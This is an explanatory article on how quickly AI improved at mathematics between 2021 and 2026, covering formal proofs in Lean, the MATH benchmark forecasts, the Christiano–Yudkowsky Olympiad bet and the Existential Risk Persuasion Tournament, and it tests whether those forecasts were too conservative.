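# How fast AI has improved at mathematics, and whether forecasts of its pace have been too cautious

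## Formal mathematics, forecasts and the test for conservatism

In 2021 the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems got most problems from school mathematics competitions wrong. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Over those five years AI researchers, mathematicians, experienced forecasters and members of the public made predictions, with numbers and dates, about what AI would achieve next. Many of those dates have now passed.

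Forecasts about mathematics are easier to settle than most forecasts about AI, because a benchmark gives a score and a computer can now check whether a proof is correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Most predictions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, concern dates that are still ahead, and forecasters do not agree on what would count as its arrival.

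### Ordinary and formal proofs

An ordinary proof is a piece of writing meant to convince other mathematicians, and it leaves out whatever its author expects them to fill in. Here is one, in two lines, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let a = 2m and b = 2n. Then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
> So a + b is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

A formal proof leaves nothing out. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The number of steps makes this a job for a computer. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs) that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The same theorem looks like this in Lean, with the variables renamed from Lean's tutorial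 *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines "even": a natural number a is even if there exists (∃) a k with a = 2k. The next line names the theorem, lists its two assumptions and, after the last single colon, states the conclusion. The rest is the proof, which takes m and n from the assumptions, gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b, and justifies the equation by rewriting it with three known facts. One of them, `Nat.mul_add`, is the rule that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n. A human reader could follow the proof if the author left that rule out, but Lean would reject it.

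Most formal proofs build on earlier work. Lean users share a library called Mathlib, and a new proof can cite any theorem in it. By Hales's count, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code.

### What a passed check guarantees

Lean sends every finished proof to a small program, the kernel, which checks that each step follows. The check is the same whether a person, a language model or blind search found the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that bugs in the search are harmless because the kernel checks only the finished proof, and that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and compare results.

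Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the false proof to a missing check in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after receiving the report. The proof also passed a week-old copy of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. It is somewhat reassuring that the proof needed a separate bug to get past each program, but de Moura warns that anyone relying on a second checker needs current versions of both.

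A more common problem is that the formal statement is wrong. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

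That mistake would be noticed, since no sound checker will accept a proof of a false statement. A true but empty statement is more dangerous. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture from 2026, has a theorem named `primes_are_odd` whose assumptions require a prime number equal to 4. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows and the checker accepts the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. A continuous function on a suitable set has a maximum, which means that there is some x where its value is at least as large as at every y. If the order is swapped, so that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as large, the theorem becomes trivial, because x can be y.

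Incomplete coverage is another worry. OpenAI released about 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of them the code does not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and in some cases the code proves an intermediate result. But a reader who saw only that one of these papers "comes with Lean code" would have wrongly concluded that the code proved its main theorem.

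A formal proof also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who examined a result that OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and showed that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof can be enough to establish a theorem, but someone still has to check the written argument.

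Buzzard suggests checking four things in any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement fairly translates the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it passes only because of a bug in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-stakes cases, it recommends that someone write the statement in a separate, trusted file and use a tool to compare it with the theorem the code proves. A person must still get the statement right. Where experts have done all this, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records for that proof, there is very little left to dispute about whether the theorem holds.

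### Four kinds of task

A forecast that AI will "do mathematics" by some year is too vague to check, because the phrase covers at least four kinds of work.

The most familiar problems come from competitions. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six a year for school students, who write full proofs for human graders. The examiners already have solutions, and they choose problems that a gifted teenager can finish in a few hours without university mathematics. AI systems have attempted such problems either by writing proofs in prose for people to grade or by writing them in Lean for its kernel to check. A system that can do one may be unable to do the other.

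Benchmark questions with known answers come in fixed sets, and the answer is usually a number or formula that a program can compare with the key. Scoring is quick and objective, but a right answer does not show that the reasoning was right, and questions can leak into the text on which developers train their models. A competition with fresh problems and human graders mostly avoids both weaknesses. The number of attempts also matters. According to the lecture on auto-formalization, solving a problem once in 8,192 tries is a different claim from solving it on the first.

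Formalization means turning a known proof into one that a computer can check. The ideas already exist, but an enormous amount of translation and gap-filling remains, as does the problem of stating everything faithfully.

Open problems are those that nobody has solved. They range from questions that a few specialists have considered briefly to the Riemann hypothesis, which may be false or may require tools that do not exist yet.

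An AI system that succeeds at one kind of mathematical task may not succeed at another, because the tasks provide different kinds of help. Olympiad problems are guaranteed to have short solutions, unlike open problems. A long published proof already supplies the argument, so a system could formalize it line by line without being able to find a new proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* makes this point about the summer of 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon, but the result alone did not imply much about research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

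AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes programs and repeatedly improves them in search of better mathematical constructions. In 2025, four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. This was real progress on open problems, but the method needs a quantity to maximise or minimise so that a computer can score each attempt, and there is no such score for a conjecture whose proof needs a new idea.

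These gaps are not necessarily wide. In February 2026, seven months after that Olympiad, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge, with varying amounts of human help. It was correct to say in 2025 that Olympiad puzzles are not research, but predicting how long the gap in AI's performance would last required a separate estimate.

### Whose forecasts, and in what form

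Members of the general public mostly meet these questions for the first time in a survey, so their answers are better evidence of what people expect than of what is likely to happen. Mathematicians know how hard the problems are, but many had little recent experience of the systems. Before the summer of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, some had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful. AI researchers follow the systems closely but may never have worked on an open problem in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field.

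Superforecasters are people, usually generalists, with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. Two projects have compared their predictions with those of experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the US public.

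Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users, scores them when a question resolves and publishes a combined community forecast. Manifold is a market in which the price of a bet can be read as a probability. Sarma and colleagues find that such platforms react to news faster than annual surveys and have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. But their users are self-selected, and a determined bettor can move the price on long-term questions with few traders.

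These forecasters express their expectations in different forms. A point forecast is a single number, such as a score of 50% on some benchmark next June. A probability distribution assigns probabilities across the possible scores, such as a 10% chance that the result is above 70%. A date forecast estimates when something will happen, and its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagree.

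Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, was 2116. A forecast should therefore be judged against the exact question asked. The date of the forecast matters too, since a similar survey a year earlier had put the median for outperforming humans at every task at 2060.

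### When a forecast is too conservative

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Testing for conservatism also requires deciding which outcomes count as fast progress. She is too conservative if those outcomes happen more often than her stated probabilities imply. This would be the case if progress were faster than her median forecast clearly more than half the time, or if scores exceeded her 90th percentile clearly more than one time in ten.

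A forecaster can be wrong without being conservative. If results keep falling outside her ranges on both sides, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident. Forecasts about AI can also predict progress that is too fast. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters placed general AI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked. The dates in the earlier forecasts passed without general AI arriving.

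Any proof found before a forecast's median date is early, so a few early proofs don't show that the forecast was too conservative. The fair test is to compare the share of theorems proved so far with the probability the forecaster gave to a proof by now. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave 2030 as the median date for each of ten theorems, and that three of them have proofs by the end of 2026. If the forecaster gave each theorem a 30% chance of being proved by then, three is the expected number.

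Now take ten independent outcomes, each of which a group thought 10% likely, and suppose that five occur. If the group was well calibrated, the chance of five or more is

P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k outcomes from ten. That is about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600. Bad luck is a poor explanation at those odds, and it is more reasonable to think that 10% was too low. The calculation does assume that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when one new model can bring about several of them, and that nobody picked the ten because they had come as surprises.

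The case that forecasts were too cautious weakens quickly with fewer hits. A perfectly calibrated group would see three or more of the ten occur about 7% of the time, two or more about 26% and at least one about 65%, so a single surprise is weak evidence, even if it involves a famous theorem.

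## The 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, as a test for language models. Forecasts from a contest that began a few months later show how fast people expected AI to improve at it, year by year.

Every problem has one final answer, which a program can mark. Here is an easy one, reworded:

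> A bag holds six marbles: one red, one green, one blue and three yellow. If you draw two, how many different pairs of colours are possible?

The answer is 7, because the four colours give six mixed pairs and a pair of yellows is the seventh. A harder problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who did not like mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

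The best AI score was 6.9%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When the researchers had it write out its working before answering, its score fell to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in the later steps.

Making GPT-2 15 times larger raised its score on MATH only from 5.4% to 6.9%. At that rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, over 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, the largest model in the study. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future, and that large gains would need new algorithms. Clark (2021) called MATH "unbeatable" in *Import AI 240*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

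### The contest and its first result

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the creators of the MATH dataset, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. They had to give a full probability distribution for each date, so we can see both how far off they were and how unlikely they had considered the actual result.

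The contest covered three benchmarks besides MATH. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how accurately an image classifier labels pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it.

The crowd's central forecasts for MATH were scores of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These looked bold at the time. Steinhardt wrote that he had expected the dataset to stay hard for a while and that the 2025 forecast had changed his expectations considerably. He said it seemed wild that scores would reach 80% by about 2028 if the trend continued.

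The results for June 2022 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Forecasters had expected scores on MATH to rise by 5.8 points, but they rose by 43.4. The result was far into the upper tail of their distribution for 2022 and close to their central forecast for 2025. In a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress as much faster than predicted.

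A well-calibrated group should see a result above its 90% range about one time in twenty. If the four results were independent, two or more would be above their ranges only about 1.4% of the time. But large language models produced both the MATH and the MMLU scores, so the results were not really independent, and the evidence is weaker than the 1.4% figure suggests.

On adversarial CIFAR-10, the forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating progress by 3.8 points, so they had not simply assumed that all of AI would move slowly. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties such as robustness were not. However, one benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when the result was within the forecasters' range.

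### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The record score came from Minerva, which Google built from PaLM, a general-purpose language model with 540 billion parameters (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). PaLM by itself scored 8.8%. The old trend in model size would have implied about 10%, so the warning that size alone would not be enough had been roughly right.

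The biggest change was in the training text. Standard programs for cleaning up web pages often strip out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. The Google team collected web pages and scientific papers with the formulas intact, and trained PaLM further on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all from this material. The team also placed four problems with worked solutions before each new question, which led the model to write out its own steps. Minerva scored 33.6% with this training and prompting.

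Writing out the steps had made GPT-2 worse a year earlier. The figures for Minerva do not show how much writing out steps helped it on MATH. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, put the typical gain on other tasks at 5 to 25 points, and the gain on one set of school word problems at about 40.

The remaining improvement came from majority voting. Minerva attempted each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and the team took the most common final answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even when most attempts fail. If a model gets the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no particular wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always pick the right one. Voting raised Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3%.

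Some of these correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked a smaller version of Minerva by hand and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers relied on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The contest counted only final answers, so this does not affect how the forecast resolved, but 50.3% somewhat overstates how many problems the model could properly solve.

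### Were the forecasters unlucky?

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasting question resolved, apparently by coincidence. If Google had waited until July, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the crowd forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

This shows how much a forecast's score can depend on a single date, but the timing only partly excuses the forecasters' error. Models could already do better than published results showed. When the Google team gave the same test to OpenAI's latest public model, it scored 19.1%, well above the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. A one-day delay also wouldn't have made the forecasts for 2023 and later any more accurate.

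Another possible excuse is Hypermind's interface, which on some questions limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about this in 2021, but later said he had not reached the limit on the MATH question for 2022. Even with a better interface, he thought it 90% likely that a score of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. The excuse is stronger for MMLU, where he saw a 40% chance that freer input would have brought the result inside his 90% range.

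Lifland's error was common. He reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly better than average, despite missing badly on both benchmarks.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard. With 60 to 70 participants, the prize money came to about $20 per person for each benchmark and year, which does not pay for much research. The best evidence against this explanation is a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and interest in AI. Samotsvety used software that put no limits on the shape of the distribution.

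Samotsvety, a well-paid group with a strong record, gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% on MATH by 2026. Minerva reached that score in 2022. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not entirely independent evidence. Even so, it is hard to blame the miss on low pay or a clumsy interface when people working without either problem made a similar mistake.

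### Would AI researchers have done better?

Steinhardt thought in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have made even worse forecasts than the crowd. His main evidence was that he had publicly called the crowd's forecasts surprisingly aggressive, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Some of his students thought the gap between him and the typical researcher was larger than he did. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

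This is weak evidence because no group of researchers had written down predictions in advance, as Steinhardt acknowledged, and his argument depends on his guess about how his views compared with theirs. The dataset's creators had also chosen its problems to be hard for existing models, and may have been unusually pessimistic for that reason. The pessimism in the original paper shows that some specialists shared his expectations, but not that the median researcher did.

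A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) partly changed his mind, judging that the AI experts in the XPT had forecast MATH better than its superforecasters did. He suspected that his earlier impression had come from casual hallway conversations, and that experts do better when they have to write down numbers with some money at stake. He also noted that the experts who volunteer for such exercises may be the better ones.

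### The second year

After the first round, Steinhardt made his own forecasts. In July 2022, his median forecast for June 2023 was 73% on MATH, compared with 74% from the Metaculus community and 64.1% from the Hypermind crowd.

He based his forecast partly on the record's past growth, which he estimated at about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that pace, the record would have reached 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of the previous pace, which gave 71%. He and his research group also listed specific possible improvements to Minerva, such as better ways to choose among its many attempts, and guessed how many points each would add. He then raised his estimate slightly towards the Metaculus figure.

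A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with further training on mathematics scored 69.6% on MATH. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so progress was slightly slower than he had expected. On MMLU the result was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus marginally ahead of himself, and both ahead of everyone else.

The Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH had improved, and the result fell within its range, but the crowd missed badly again on MMLU. Its median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

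One good year is limited evidence. Steinhardt was ranking his own forecasts on just two benchmarks, and he had also written the rules and had the final say on how the MATH question resolved, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". Forecasting had also become easier, because the record was already 50.3% and could rise by less than 50 points, and everyone now knew about the techniques that had surprised the crowd in 2022. Still, the Metaculus forecasts are good evidence that people could adjust to faster progress once they had seen it.

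### Saturation and the worry about leaked answers

As scores rose, the contest's rules began to exclude some of the best results. The team that scored 69.6% had also found a better way than majority voting to choose among a model's attempts, which added about ten points, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the team had trained the method on data the contest did not allow. In August 2023 another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. That result came after the June deadline, and the rules also prohibited such tools. The original competitions mostly ban calculators, and many of their problems become easy for anyone who can write a short program to try a thousand possible answers.

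*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result by 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd had expected a score of only 52% by mid-2025. The Metaculus median for June 2025 was much closer by July 2022, but at 88% it was still too low. With scores this high, the benchmark was saturated, meaning that it could no longer do much to separate good systems from better ones.

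They also raise the question of whether the answers had leaked into the training text, since many MATH problems are on the public web with their solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva for this, mostly using a smaller version of the model:

- They took the 100 problems on which its correct answers had the most votes, searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for close matches, and found none of the problems there.
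- They reworded 20 problems that the model had solved, or changed the numbers, and saw no clear tendency for it to do worse on the new versions.
- They threw out generated solutions that closely resembled the official ones, and the accuracy of the vote held up.

Twenty problems is a small sample, and the search did not cover all of PaLM's original training text. But the three checks agree, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the jump in 2022.

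Outsiders cannot run the same search on later models such as GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published enough about the training data. Memorisation may well have raised the later scores, but it would have to account for more than 40 of the 94.8 points for the 2021 forecast for 2025 to be correct. AI models also did well on the new problems in the 2025 Olympiad, which they could not have memorised.

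## Predictions of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Starting in 2021, forecasters also treated a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a target for AI, and several estimated the probability that AI would win one by a given date.

The contest lasts two days. Contestants have four and a half hours each day for three problems, usually one easy, one medium and one hard. Most high-school students could not solve even the easier ones. Each proof can earn up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, graders give partial credit sparingly, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

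About the top 8% of contestants win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the score needed for gold changes from year to year. Gold took four complete solutions in three of the ten contests up to 2024 and five in the other seven. People and AI systems also find different problems hard, so an AI system could win gold in a year whose problems suited it and miss it the next year without having got worse.

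### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, were looking for a question on which their views of AI progress led to different predictions. They chose whether an AI system built before the contest would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

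Christiano first put the probability of a gold medal at 4%. He then considered how a very good theorem-proving program would do on ten past contests, and judged gold unlikely in four, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. Within a week he had doubled his estimate to 8%, although AI had not changed. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and roughly doubled the Metaculus estimate, which was about 8% at the time.

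Christiano expected that if an AI won gold, it would be a program that searched for formal proofs. He thought such a program could work through geometry, inequalities and certain kinds of equation, which would be enough for gold in a year when the problems suited it. He considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, where each problem tends to need its own idea. He therefore also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests.

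The two men staked their reputations instead of money, and Christiano calculated how strongly each result should count as evidence. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit of evidence. No medal would favour Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit. If this calculation is taken literally, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. One reader objected that this update was far too large for a question neither man had put much effort into, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less.

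AI systems reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. His prediction about the hardest problem did better. He had decided in advance to count the sixth problem as the hardest, unless it was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case he would count the third. That exception applied in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved the sixth problem, which almost no contestant solved, but failed on the third. In 2025 no AI solved the sixth.

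Before the 2025 contest, Christiano discussed his forecast in the comments on a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He called his early numbers a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He also thought public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so he attributed only part of the error to a careless first guess.

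He also raised a selection problem. Yudkowsky had picked this question because he and Christiano disagreed about it most, so Christiano was more likely to have forecast it badly than a question picked at random. In any case, an 8% event happening once is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence about caution in general if other groups, asked about several outcomes, had made the same mistake.

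### Metaculus and Manifold

In late 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus was that an open-source AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2039 (*When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, 2021). By the time 284 people had made forecasts, the median had moved about 13 years earlier, to April 2026, with half of the probability between February 2025 and March 2028.

Both medians are hard to score against July 2025 because the systems that reached gold that month were not open-source. Yudkowsky had complained about the open-source condition, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a correct prediction about technical ability resolve as wrong. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* dropped that condition but still required the public to have access to the model. Its median, from only 15 forecasters,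 was November 2025. The 2025 winners were experimental models that the public could not yet use.

Manifold traders gave higher odds than Christiano from the start. Shortly after he published the two predictions, a reader opened the market on them, and one trader reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%, which was still several times Christiano's figure. The same trader complained that the bet would lock up money for years. A market's price can stay too high when sceptics have little reason to bet, so the early price may have been closer to the truth partly by accident.

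The price was 69% after DeepMind's silver-level result in July 2024 and 45% at one point in 2025 before that year's contest. A fall is understandable, since the 2024 system had taken days to solve some problems and Christiano's terms allowed four and a half hours for each day's paper. Just before the contest, people who followed it closely thought a gold medal was about as likely as not.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

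The Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to a much larger group in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute wanted to collect predictions about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants.

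Participants worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for accuracy, for written arguments that persuaded others, and for predicting what other participants would forecast. Many of the questions will not resolve for decades, so the institute used the last bonus to test whether people who are good at predicting their peers are also good at predicting events.

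Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite the payments, neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months. The format may partly explain this. Former participants complained of hasty notes, replies that took more than a week and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

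By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks in these questions, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
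|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' estimates about one in 500. The outcomes were not independent, because better language models drove them all. Even so, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The superforecasters' estimates therefore imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four happening. The experts' estimates imply at most 8.6%, which is within the range of ordinary bad luck.

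The superforecasters also had time to respond to Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH at the end of the tournament's first month, because participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Metaculus users took that result into account within weeks and forecast the next year's score well. However, the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had not seen the public interest and investment that followed.

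The experts' better showing may rest on very few people. Between five and nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about general AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If the numbers were similar for the Olympiad, replacing a couple of experts could have changed the 8.6% noticeably. The experts were also unusual for their professions. About 42% had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where advanced AI is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

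Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical member of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. That comparison covers every subject in the tournament, so it does not show how the public did on mathematics alone.

Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change from the current value and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on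 the Olympiad, since no AI had won a medal of any colour by 2022. Extending the trend would not have helped much either, because, as Christiano had pointed out, there was practically no trend to extend.

Participants were instead too optimistic about climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

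So these forecasters were not sceptical of new technology in general. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting their own field to move fast, and not only from knowing more about it.

### From silver to a perfect score

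In 2024, two DeepMind systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems. AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, solved three, and the geometry specialist AlphaGeometry 2 solved the other. Their score was good enough for a silver medal, although four complete solutions would have won gold in some other years. AlphaProof took up to several days, much longer than the contest allows.

In 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to the company's announcement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs, also solved those five. Five teenagers beat all of these systems with perfect scores, Popular Science reported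 in *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

AI models caught up with the top teenage contestants a year later. In July 2026 the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, announced that its model had scored 42 out of 42, the first perfect score by an AI model (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system at about the same time. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline, without human help, for the Olympiad's organisers to grade, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

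Those two systems were not exceptional. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same paper to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for all four. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents. That was enough for gold in 2026, when the cutoff was 29, but would not have been in 2025, when it was 35, so medals are a poor way to compare AI systems.

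### How language models learned to write proofs

AlphaProof could only do mathematics, but the 2025 medals came from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Minerva had learned mathematics by predicting the next word in human-written text. Reasoning models start the same way, then learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning.

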